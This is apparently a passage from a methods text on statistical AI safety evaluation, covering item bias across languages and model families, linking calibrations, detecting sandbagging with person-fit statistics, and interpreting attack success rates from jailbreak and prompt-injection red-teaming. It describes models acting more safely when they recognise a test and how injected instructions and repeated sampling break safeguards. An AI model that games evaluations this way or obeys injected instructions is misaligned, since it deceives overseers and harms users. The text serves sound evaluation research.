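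### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from two groups have the same trait level but different chances of passing it. To detect DIF, a tester has to compare models at the same trait level, because a gap in pass rates can also come from a difference in the trait. If one developer's models refuse a harmful request 90 percent of the time and another's 60 percent, the first developer's models may be safer.

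In the Mantel–Haenszel method, the tester sorts the models into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of passing the item within each band, and pools the results. Suppose that in one band 40 of 50 models from group A pass an item, and 30 of 50 from group B. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. If the other bands show a similar ratio, the item is easier for group A by about one unit of log-odds. For an item with a discrimination of 1, that equals one unit of difficulty.

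Logistic regression can also detect an advantage that changes with the trait level. It predicts the answer from the total score, the group, and the product of the two. If the product improves the prediction, the item discriminates better in one group than in the other. Lord's test fits the item's curve separately in each group, then checks whether the difficulties and discriminations differ by more than estimation error would explain.

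Total scores from an adaptive test are useless for this matching, because safe and unsafe models both pass about half their items. Testers can instead match on θ, or on total scores from models that have answered the whole pool. But if half the items are easier for group A, either measure will be too high for that group, and the remaining items will wrongly appear harder for it. Testers therefore put the groups on a common scale using anchors, which are items they believe to be free of DIF.

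### One familiar item in a short test

Suppose a pool has 400 items, all with a difficulty of 0. One item has a discrimination of 2, and the others have a discrimination of 1. A developer has trained its models on the item with the higher discrimination, so they always pass it.

A model with a θ of 0 should have had a 50 percent chance of passing the item. In the 400-item test, the extra half a pass raises its share of safe answers from 50 to 50.1 percent and its estimated θ by 0.01. In a ten-item test that includes the item, its estimated θ rises by about 0.3.

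The short length only partly explains this. If evaluators drew the ten items at random, the familiar item would appear in one test out of 40, and its average effect would be about the same as in the full test. But the maximum-information rule picks the item that discriminates best at the starting estimate, which is the familiar one, so every model would get it first.

An evaluator is unlikely to notice the error in one test, because the standard error of these ten items is about 0.55. Testing more models from the same developer reduces the noise but not the advantage. Calibration can make the error worse if the developer's models are also safer than average, because their perfect record on the item makes it look even more discriminating.

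Leaked items are an obvious cause of such an advantage, but a developer may also have trained on similar requests without ever seeing the item. Or a judge may recognize one model family's style of refusal more reliably than another's.

### Evidence from translated prompts

Invariance is convenient to test across languages because the same models can answer every version of an item. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* with MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models from five closed families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most at several sampling settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million replies.

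They extended the two-parameter model to separate four reasons why a reply might be less safe in another language:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

- b is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- δ is how much safer this model is in this language than in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes all prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is the DIF.

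The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because if every τ in a language rose by 1 and γ fell by 1, the predictions would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τs close to zero. They also used a prior that pulls most of the other τs towards zero unless the data strongly support a shift.

In Javanese, 44 percent of the other 275 prompts were harder than in English after allowing for the language's general effect. The share was 34 percent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 percent in the other seven languages. Estimates of these shifts from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, so the shifts were not just noise. They also improved predictions of held-out answers. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, the full model gave the safe one a higher probability 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent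 for a version without τ.

A few shifts came from bad translations, such as one that turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it. But translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ. Native speakers also found accurately translated prompts that referred to things foreign to the culture, such as American slurs.

Families also differed in how safe they were in each language. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Grok's non-reasoning configurations gave unsafe replies to 35.4 percent of English prompts and 18.8 percent of Bengali ones. The fitted model represents this as a difference in δ, not as DIF in particular items, but it still matters for comparison because an adaptive test that mixed languages could rank Grok higher or lower depending on which languages the program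 selected.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* looked for DIF on capability benchmarks. About 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and 400 general knowledge questions in seven (Global MMLU). The study calibrated each language separately. The quarter of items whose difficulty rank was most stable served as anchors, and the study compared the rest with their English versions:

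| Benchmark | Tested items that shifted | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 units |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 units |

Since the anchors were the most stable items, the shares for the whole benchmarks are lower, at about 36 and 24 percent. They are still large enough to distort scores on a short test. If each item's difficulty is typically off by 1.1 units in a random direction, the errors average out to about 0.07 units over 250 equally informative items, but to about 0.35 over ten.

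Discriminations transferred between languages much less well than difficulties. Item rankings correlated at about 0.5 for difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. An adaptive test in Swahili that used English discriminations would therefore be poor at selecting the items that discriminate well in Swahili.

This affected item selection even in fixed tests. The study selected half of each benchmark's items using data from one language, then used those items to rank AI models in another. On Global MMLU, the resulting ranking correlated with the full-benchmark ranking at 0.88 when the statistical model used for selection included only item difficulty, and at 0.78 when it also included discrimination. On MGSM, both correlations were around 0.95, probably because translation affects arithmetic problems less than general-knowledge questions.

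### What is untested across model families

Both studies compared versions of an item, not families of models. It is still unknown whether a given safety item is equally hard for a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok model with the same θ, although evaluators most often want to compare models across families.

One result from Zhang and colleagues bears indirectly on invariance. When they left a whole model family out of the fit, their statistical model ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 83 percent of the time. A table of average pass rates for each prompt in each language did slightly better, at 86 percent. This isn't a clean test of invariance, because the trait levels of an unseen family are also unknown.

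There are also signs that individual models deviate from the shared curves. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, calibrated items for four categories of behaviour on nine models from four families, then repeated the calibration with each model left out in turn. Leaving out one model typically moved an item's difficulty by about 0.1 units, 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as the fitted model predicts. The θ of the model left out changed by only 0.08 units at most, but each θ came from at least 183 items, and such deviations largely cancel over that many items but would cancel much less over ten.

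Testing directly whether an item's difficulty differs between model families requires many models per family. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on, 36 come from Alibaba, 17 from OpenAI and six from Anthropic. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that matches the models' level, and the evaluator knows every model's θ exactly. To reach two standard errors, the item's difficulty for a family would have to differ from its difficulty for all the other models by about 0.7 units for Alibaba, 1.0 for OpenAI and 1.7 for Anthropic. Real conditions are worse. Testing 5,000 items at the usual 5 percent threshold would also produce about 250 apparent shifts by chance alone.

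Testing groups of items is more realistic. An evaluator could calibrate the pool without one model family, estimate θ for each model in that family from the whole pool, and check whether the family passes more items in some harm category than those estimates predict. Random errors partly cancel over a few hundred items, so this check could detect smaller shifts. No check of this kind can detect an advantage that applies equally to every item, because it has the same effect on the results as a higher θ.

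### Keeping the mix of content fixed

Two models' scores can also mean different things because their items cover different behaviour. Refusal strictness and truthfulness, two of the three factors behind the safety benchmarks, are almost unrelated. If a pool contains both kinds of items and the program fits a single θ, the estimate is roughly an average of the two traits, weighted by how many items of each kind the model received.

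Suppose a model is one unit above average in refusal strictness and one unit below average in truthfulness, and all the items are equally informative. Its θ comes out at about 0.6 if it answers eight refusal items and two truthfulness items, but at about −0.6 if it answers two refusal items and eight truthfulness items. The estimates differ even though the model is the same and both sets of parameters may be correct.

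Adaptive selection tends to create such imbalances because it chooses items only for the information they provide. If the refusal items have higher discriminations, most models will get mostly refusal items. If the hardest items in the pool are about truthfulness, the safest models will get more of them, so scores at the safe end of the scale will reflect truthfulness more than scores elsewhere.

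Content balancing prevents this by fixing each category's share of the test in advance. The evaluator decides, for example, that half of each test should cover refusals, 30 percent truthfulness and 20 percent over-refusal. Before each question, the program finds the category furthest below its target share and picks the most informative item within it. This makes scores somewhat less precise, because the most informative item overall may belong to a category that already has its share.

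A fixed mix makes the scores comparable, but it may still combine benchmarks that don't make sense to average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on AHB, which disguises harmful requests stylistically, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA (a correlation of −0.56). Averaging two such benchmarks cancels out much of what each measures. The same happens with OR-Bench-Hard and the harmful-request benchmarks unless the evaluator reverses one of the scores.

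Evaluators can avoid the problem by running a separate adaptive test for each trait and reporting a θ for each. That takes more items in total, but nobody has to decide how much truthfulness makes up for a failure to refuse. If a regulator needs a single number, the evaluator can combine the θs afterwards with published weights.

### Linking separate calibrations

A scale has no natural zero or unit, so two calibrations on different panels of models give numbers that can't be compared directly. Linking converts one scale into the other, usually through anchor items that both panels have answered.

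Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the old calibration, and −0.3 and 0.8 in the new one. The items are the same, so the differences must come from the panels. One new unit equals 1.0/0.8, or 1.25, old units. The conversion that also matches the averages is

θ(old) = 1.25 × θ(new) + 0.575

A model with a new θ of 1 is therefore at 1.825 on the old scale, and the average model of the new panel is at 0.575. The new panel is safer and more varied than the old one. The evaluator converts item difficulties in the same way and divides the discriminations by 1.25.

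The conversion is accurate only if the anchors stay equally difficult. If the developers of the models in the new panel have trained on four of ten anchors and made each one unit easier, the average anchor difficulty in old units falls by 0.4, and every model in the new panel gets a score about 0.4 too high. The evaluator can detect this by checking whether the four items moved relative to the other six. If all ten had become easier by the same amount, the data would look the same as if the models had become safer.

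Zhang and colleagues tested how well their method of choosing anchors handles this by simulating data in which some prompts had shifted in difficulty. When half the prompts had shifted, in both directions equally, only 4 percent of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts. When all the shifts went in the same direction, 60 percent were, which is worse than picking anchors at random. Safety evaluators have reason to worry about the second case, because leaks and safety training would both push difficulties in one direction. Keeping the anchors secret and choosing them for content as well as statistics would help.

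Models that answer every set of items can also link separate calibrations. Li and colleagues divided each benchmark into 6 to 50 batches of items and calibrated each batch separately. The same models answered every batch, which kept the batches on a common scale. Tests for people can rarely be linked this way, because few people will answer thousands of questions.

This method requires the linking models to stay the same, which is easy to ensure for open-weight models but not for hosted ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to hosted models again, the median model got a different verdict on 2.8 percent of the Do-Not-Answer items. On TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can change the judge's verdict, the figure was 25 percent. One model's answers had changed so much in two months that its provider had probably altered what it served under that name.

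Evaluators can also extend an existing scale without refitting all of it. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, keep the parameters of earlier items fixed while calibrating a new dataset, so scores on the old items keep their meaning. Any error in the old parameters then carries over to the new ones.

Helm and colleagues predict a model's benchmark score without using item parameters. Their method converts questions and replies into lists of numbers that represent their content, measures how similar two models' replies to similar questions are, and predicts a model's score from the scores of models that reply similarly. With eight questions per benchmark, the average error on the datastore was 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.081 for a plain average of the eight results. On a second collection of benchmarks, the plain average was more accurate (0.092 against 0.109). In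 a safety evaluation, the method may give a safe model's score to a model that replies like safe models to almost everything but complies with a few dangerous requests.

### When new models outrun the calibration panel

Item parameters can become outdated in two ways. New models may be safer than any in the calibration panel, so that no item is hard enough for them. An item's difficulty may also change relative to that of other items, for example because developers have trained models against a well-known jailbreak.

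Wang and colleagues studied the first case. They froze the item difficulties from their nine-model panel and tested five models from families outside it, with 183 to 416 items per category. They compared each model's θ from a short adaptive test with its θ from all the items. Seven of the 20 combinations of model and category fell outside the panel's range, three of them in the refusal of harmful requests.

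| Category | Average gap, models within the panel's range | Average gap, models outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Over-refusal | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Resistance to flattery and pressure | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Following constrained instructions | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The gaps were larger outside the range in three of the four categories. In the fourth, the only model outside the range was just beyond its edge. With one to four models per cell, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern matches the information formula's prediction that items far below a model's level provide little information about that level.

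Falcon-H1R-7B is the clearest case. The panel's refusal scores ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, while Falcon scored 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set of items. Wang and colleagues' program then searched for prompts that Falcon passed about half the time, ran them on the panel to calibrate them, and added 47 to the scale. Falcon's estimate fell to 3.28 when the new items were combined with all the old ones, and to 3.12 when they were combined with only the old items from the adaptive test.

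An adaptive test can also fail to show that a model is outside the panel's range. On resistance to pressure, the panel's highest θ was 2.18. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 3.13 on the full set but 1.78 on the adaptive test, which is within that range.

Adding well-matched items did not always make scores from different item sets agree. With the new items included, phi-4's refusal score was 2.26 when the estimate also used all the old items and 2.80 when it used only the old items from the adaptive test. The standard errors were 0.03 and 0.05, so the gap is more than ten times the larger error. Two sets of items would be very unlikely to give one model such different scores if every item measured the same trait and had the right curve. Wang and colleagues gave all items the same discrimination, which may be part of the reason. The reported standard error is a poor guide to how much phi-4's score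 would change with different items.

The other kind of ageing, a change in the items themselves, is DIF between models grouped by release date. Evaluators can check for it by running the anchors on a panel of recent models, linking the new calibration to the old one, and looking for items whose parameter estimates have changed. Ling and colleagues recommend testing shortened benchmarks on newly released models and refreshing the benchmarks when they stop separating models well. Neither safety study reports such a test.

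### Models that behave differently when tested

All these methods assume that a model's answers reflect its usual behaviour, but a model that recognizes a test might behave more safely than it does in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this sandbagging, though the term more often means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability.

They tried to catch it with person-fit statistics, which measure how odd a set of answers is for a model with a given θ. The usual one starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

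l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

Here x is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and P is the chance of a safe answer at the model's estimated θ. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10 percent chance of passing each of five hard ones. If it passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones, its l_z is 1.1. If it instead fails two of the easy items and passes two of the hard ones, it still gives five safe answers, but its l_z is −3.2.

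In the experiment, a system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In the uniform version, this instruction applied to every item. One selective version applied it only to the model's weakest harm category, and the other only when a trigger phrase appeared. The test was a fixed set of 196 HarmBench items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any run whose l_z was below −0.87, a cutoff that also flags 10 percent of 171 models that had no such instruction.

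| Check | Selective sandbagging flagged | Uniform sandbagging flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Person-fit alone | 80–100%, depending on the version and wording | 35% |
| Person-fit plus comparison with an earlier θ | 94–97% | 94–97% |

Person-fit misses most uniform sandbagging because a model that is more cautious about everything gives the same answers as a model with a higher θ. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate catches it. Uniform sandbagging raised θ by a median of 1.69 units, while the selective kinds raised it by 0.24 to 0.35.

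These detection rates are uncertain because each combination of version and wording had only 10 or 11 runs. The lowest selective result, 8 out of 10, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections. If five of 100 models sandbag selectively and the check catches 90 percent of them, it will flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten honest models. Adding the second check can only increase false alarms.

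Comparing a model's θ with an earlier one has its own limits. A new model has no earlier θ, and a model that was already sandbagging at the first measurement will show no change. A large rise may also come from real safety training. Finally, these models were following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their experiments don't show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

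Person-fit statistics are much weaker in adaptive tests. When P is one half, ln P and ln(1 − P) are equal, so an item adds the same amount to l whether the model passes or fails it. If every item in a ten-item test is perfectly matched to the model, all 1,024 possible sets of answers are equally probable. The standard deviation of l is then zero, and l_z is undefined. In a real test, the match is imperfect, especially for the first few items, so some sets of answers are less probable than others. But the test contains few of the very easy and very hard items that made the odd answers stand out in the example.

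Comparing θs over time still works with an adaptive test, since it needs only the two estimates and their errors. Evaluators can therefore still check for uniform sandbagging, but they lose most of the check for selective sandbagging. They can recover some of it by counting results by category. A model that passes all five of its fraud items and fails all five of its weapons items has an ordinary l_z, but the split between categories is suspicious.

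They can also add a fixed block of items that range from very easy to very hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 100 items instead of 196, and person-fit flagged all 11 runs that targeted one category. They did not try shorter sets. Adding 100 such items to a ten-item adaptive test would make it 11 times as long, or about a quarter of the full HarmBench benchmark.

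## What an attack success rate measures when the attacker adapts

Adaptive red teams work without calibrated items, so evaluators usually compare models by their attack success rates (ASRs). Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound because either the two rates estimate different quantities or at least one of them is a poor estimate.

They draw a parallel with medicine. Suppose 65 percent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 percent on the old one, but researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. The comparison means little, however many patients took part. No reasonable medical study would make this comparison, but red-teaming studies often make similar ones.

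### What two rates must have in common

An ASR usually measures the share of goals the attacker achieves. The attacker may send hundreds of probes for one goal, such as getting help with a phishing website, and the evaluation still counts at most one success.

To pin down what an ASR estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion is the rule for which replies count as harmful.
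- The goals are a population of harmful requests, which the tested requests should represent.
- The conditions are everything that limits or helps the attacker, such as the number of attempts, knowledge of the model and the chance to practise on it.

The estimand is the probability that an attacker working under those conditions achieves a goal picked at random from that population. Two ASRs are comparable if their estimands match and each is a valid measurement. Otherwise the rates can differ even when the models are equally safe.

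### What a search budget does

If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The term (1 − p)^K is the chance that all K attempts fail. When p is 1 percent, the attacker succeeds 39 percent of the time with 50 attempts and 98 percent of the time with 392.

The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 5 percent chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the goal. Model B has a 50 percent chance of failing on each attempt for a fifth of the goals and never fails on the rest.

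| Attempts per goal | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

Model A is safer against an attacker who asks once, but model B is safer against one who keeps trying. Both rankings are correct, so an evaluator has to decide which attacker matters before choosing how many attempts to allow.

The chance of a successful attack on a real model also varies from goal to goal. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers using prompt injections, which hide instructions in content that the model processes, broke through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent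 with 100. Some goals must have been much harder than others, or attempts at the same goal tended to fail together.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook describes a common pattern in such curves. When many goals have a tiny chance of success per attempt, the share of goals still unbroken after K attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to K^(−c), where c depends on how many goals have chances close to zero. If c is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. Opus 4.5's unbroken share fell from 66 to 37 percent between ten and 100 attempts, which is close to halving, though two points can't confirm the pattern. The textbook recommends reporting the spread of success chances across goals, because it determines the ASR for any number of attempts.

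If attempts are independent repeats, evaluators can calculate the success rate over many attempts from the one-attempt rate. An adaptive attacker learns from refusals, so its chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next, or it may stay low if the attacker keeps pursuing a bad idea. Evaluators therefore have to measure how an adaptive attacker's success rate changes with the number of attempts, rather than calculate it from the one-attempt rate.

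### A published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared a new attack method with an established one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method had an attack success rate of 0.89, and GCG had 0.31. The study's researchers collected 392 replies per goal for the new method, eight under each of 49 model settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. They collected one reply per goal for GCG.

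The 0.89 is therefore roughly a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-attempt rate, so the two figures don't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 attack prompts worked, since GCG produces 500 prompts while searching for its final one.

To see what had produced the high figure, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests, this time collecting 49 replies per request under every setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where a model's choice of words is most random, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

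The one-attempt rate can stay the same while the best-of-49 rate rises, because randomness spreads the chance of compliance over more requests. If a model always complies with 20 percent of requests and never with the others, both rates are 20 percent. If it instead has a 20 percent chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, the one-attempt rate is still 20 percent, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100 percent.

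Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. An earlier study had compared 17 attack methods, counting a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts worked. It had tried each unmodified request only once, and the ASR for these on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

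The two studies did not use identical judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The rise from 0.31 to 0.83 still shows that repetition is a strong baseline. A new attack method should beat repetition at the same number of attempts before anyone credits the method's design.

### Attacks developed on another model

Attackers do better against a model they have practised on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a prompt-injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks people devised in public competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions typically do worse, because the attacks are often tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets.

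The same bias can make a new model look better than its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models' refusals. OpenAI expected low refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreak tests is 91.5 percent for Astra and 59 percent for Sol. If those tests use similar prompts, some of the gap may exist because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

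OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that had not generated Astra's training data. This helps show that Astra hasn't just learned to resist one attacker's style, but not how it would fare against an attacker that had practised on it as much as earlier attackers had practised on Sol. OpenAI's multi-turn test is better suited to comparing models, because the attackers respond to each model's answers. It reports how often a model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, for different values of n.

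Choosing an attack after seeing the results also inflates an ASR. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 attack templates on the same 50 goals, and each template has a true success rate of 30 percent. If the templates' results are independent, the best one will score about 42 percent on average, by luck. Some studies report the best template's score on the same goals used to select it. Testing that template on new goals would remove this bias.

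### Goals that are not harmful

A high ASR can also mean that the requests were harmless. The 160 requests in the comparison of 17 methods, ten in each of 16 categories, were supposed to break AI providers' usage policies. A single unmodified attempt succeeded 31 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. In categories such as adult content, the rate reached 80 to 94 percent.

One of the adult-content requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering them would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. They also checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, and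 a truthful "yes" would have counted as a successful attack.

The original study reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked best in the politics category, with an ASR above 0.80. To compare categories this way, evaluators would need requests of similar severity in each, or requests that reflect how people use the model. They could also reweight the results if they knew the mix of real requests, but any harmless requests in the test would still be harmless.

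The 0.83 for plain repetition also comes from these 160 requests, so some of those successes were probably just answers to ordinary questions. This makes 0.83 weaker evidence that persistence can overcome safety training, but it is still a fair baseline for the 17 methods, which were tested on the same requests.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's mistakes bias an ASR just as they bias a weighted failure rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In their example, two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of replies from either model. The mistakes differ, however:

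| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies detected | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| True failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Models A and B each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. For model A, the judge correctly flags 38 of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 8 of the harmless ones, for a total of 46. For model B, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a total of 60. The totals differ only because of the judge's errors, and testing more goals would make this false difference look more certain.

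In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed the order of two models' ASRs. Claude Haiku scored 24 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 percent with a rule-based judge, but 64 and 36 percent with a ChatGPT judge. The attack method can also affect the judge's accuracy. Some attacks add strings of nonsense that may lead the model to produce confused replies, which common judges sometimes mistake for harmful help.

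False alarms do much more damage when an evaluation counts the best of many attempts. If a model never gives harmful replies but the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of them at random, its ASR will be 1 percent with one attempt, 39 percent with 50 and 98 percent with 392. People should therefore check flagged replies before the evaluation counts a goal as achieved, and they should also check a sample of the replies that the judge passed from each model.

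### What an unsuccessful campaign is worth

An attacker's failure to break a model is some evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities. Kaur uses q₁ for the chance that the attack campaign would elicit harm from a model with elevated risk, and q₀ for the same chance for a model with acceptable risk.

A clean result has probability 1 − q₁ for the riskier kind of model and 1 − q₀ for the acceptable kind. Kaur measures its value in bits:

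evidence = |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is the riskier kind. The following examples start with even odds:

| q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from one clean campaign | Chance that the model is the riskier kind, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits | 50% |

Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and they don't describe any real red team. All three campaigns break the riskier model 90 percent of the time, so they would all produce the same ASR on that model. They differ in how often they break an acceptable model. If a campaign breaks almost every model, evaluators learn little when it succeeds. If it breaks both kinds of model equally often, they learn nothing when it fails.

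A larger search budget makes a success weaker evidence of elevated risk and a failure stronger evidence that the model is acceptable. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of breaking a riskier model and a 1 percent chance of breaking an acceptable one. With one attempt, a success multiplies the odds of elevated risk by five, while a failure hardly changes them (0.06 bits). With 100 independent attempts, at least one success multiplies the odds by only 1.6, because 63 percent of such searches would break the acceptable model too. If all 100 attempts fail, the odds fall by a factor of about 60 (6 bits). An attack success rate of 90 percent after a very large search may therefore be less alarming than it sounds.

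Evaluators can easily overstate the number of trials. If a red-teamer sends 100 probes and uses each reply to devise the next, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A mistaken idea at the start may spoil all 100 probes. If every probe fails, treating them as independent random tests would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that probes succeed less than 3 percent of the time. Counted as one trial, the campaign supports only the conclusion, at the same confidence level, that such campaigns succeed less than 95 percent of the time.

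Getting more evidence requires independent campaigns, which start from scratch with a different operator or random seed and share no information. The bits from such campaigns can be added. Five clean campaigns with rates of 0.90 and 0.85 give 2.92 bits, less than a single clean campaign with rates of 0.90 and 0.10. If all the teams rely on the same published tricks, their failures are not fully independent, and adding their bits overstates the evidence.

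The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds of elevated risk must fall to 1 to 100 before release. That takes 6.6 bits of evidence, which requires three clean campaigns of the better kind in the table or 12 of the weaker kind.

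### Testing the red team on a known failure

Evaluators can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability or weakness. They run the same kind of campaign on it and record how often the campaign succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the resulting success rate.

The control has to resemble the problem the red team is looking for. A model with its safety training removed can show whether testers can draw out a capability, but it is too easy a target to show whether they can find a hidden jailbreak. An older version with a known, unpatched jailbreak would be a better control for that, as long as the testers don't know about the jailbreak.

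A few control runs give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the control, the 95 percent interval for q₁ runs from about 0.56 to 0.997. With q₀ at 0.10, a clean result on the real target could provide anywhere from 1 to 8.5 bits of evidence.

Estimating q₀ is even harder, because evaluators need a model they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when evaluators can't measure it, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence. Positive controls also mislead if the target behaves more safely when it recognizes a test. The campaign would then be less likely to expose the target than to expose the control, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

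### Results by number of attempts

Developers often leave out what readers need for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result, in Anthropic's document for Claude 2, was four failures among 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't recover the failure rate per reply.

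Success rates reported by number of attempts are more useful, such as the recent figures VentureBeat describes for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt injections never worked in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they worked 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. With these results, readers can compare the two environments for the attack tested and see that the safeguards help even against a persistent attacker.

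Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has the most detailed example, which uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan tested two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results without Anthropic's prompt injection detectors, and each model could reason before answering.

| Model | Older attacker, successful attempts | Older attacker, scenarios broken | Stronger attacker, successful attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios broken |
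|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and worse against the stronger one. Their ranking therefore depends on the attack program, even when the scenarios and budget stay the same. Sonnet 5's first place is more robust because it did best against both attackers.

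The share of successful attempts and the share of broken scenarios also measure different things. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 2.7 percent chance of success, the older attacker would have broken almost all 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. It broke 27, so its successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. The stronger attacker broke nearly every scenario for every model, so the scenario counts now hardly distinguish the models.

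Small differences in these counts could easily be due to chance. For example, the gap between 31 and 27 broken scenarios is about one standard error if the results are independent. Both attackers had trained on the 40 test scenarios, which Anthropic calls a deliberately permissive threat model, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed in scenarios they had not seen.

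These rates are appropriate for a customer who uses the whole system, but they do not measure Fable 5.1's own robustness. When Anthropic's safety classifiers detect a risky request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests in the older attacker's test and about 64 percent in the stronger attacker's. In both tests, every successful attack was on a reply from Opus 4.8.

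### Comparing one developer's results with another's

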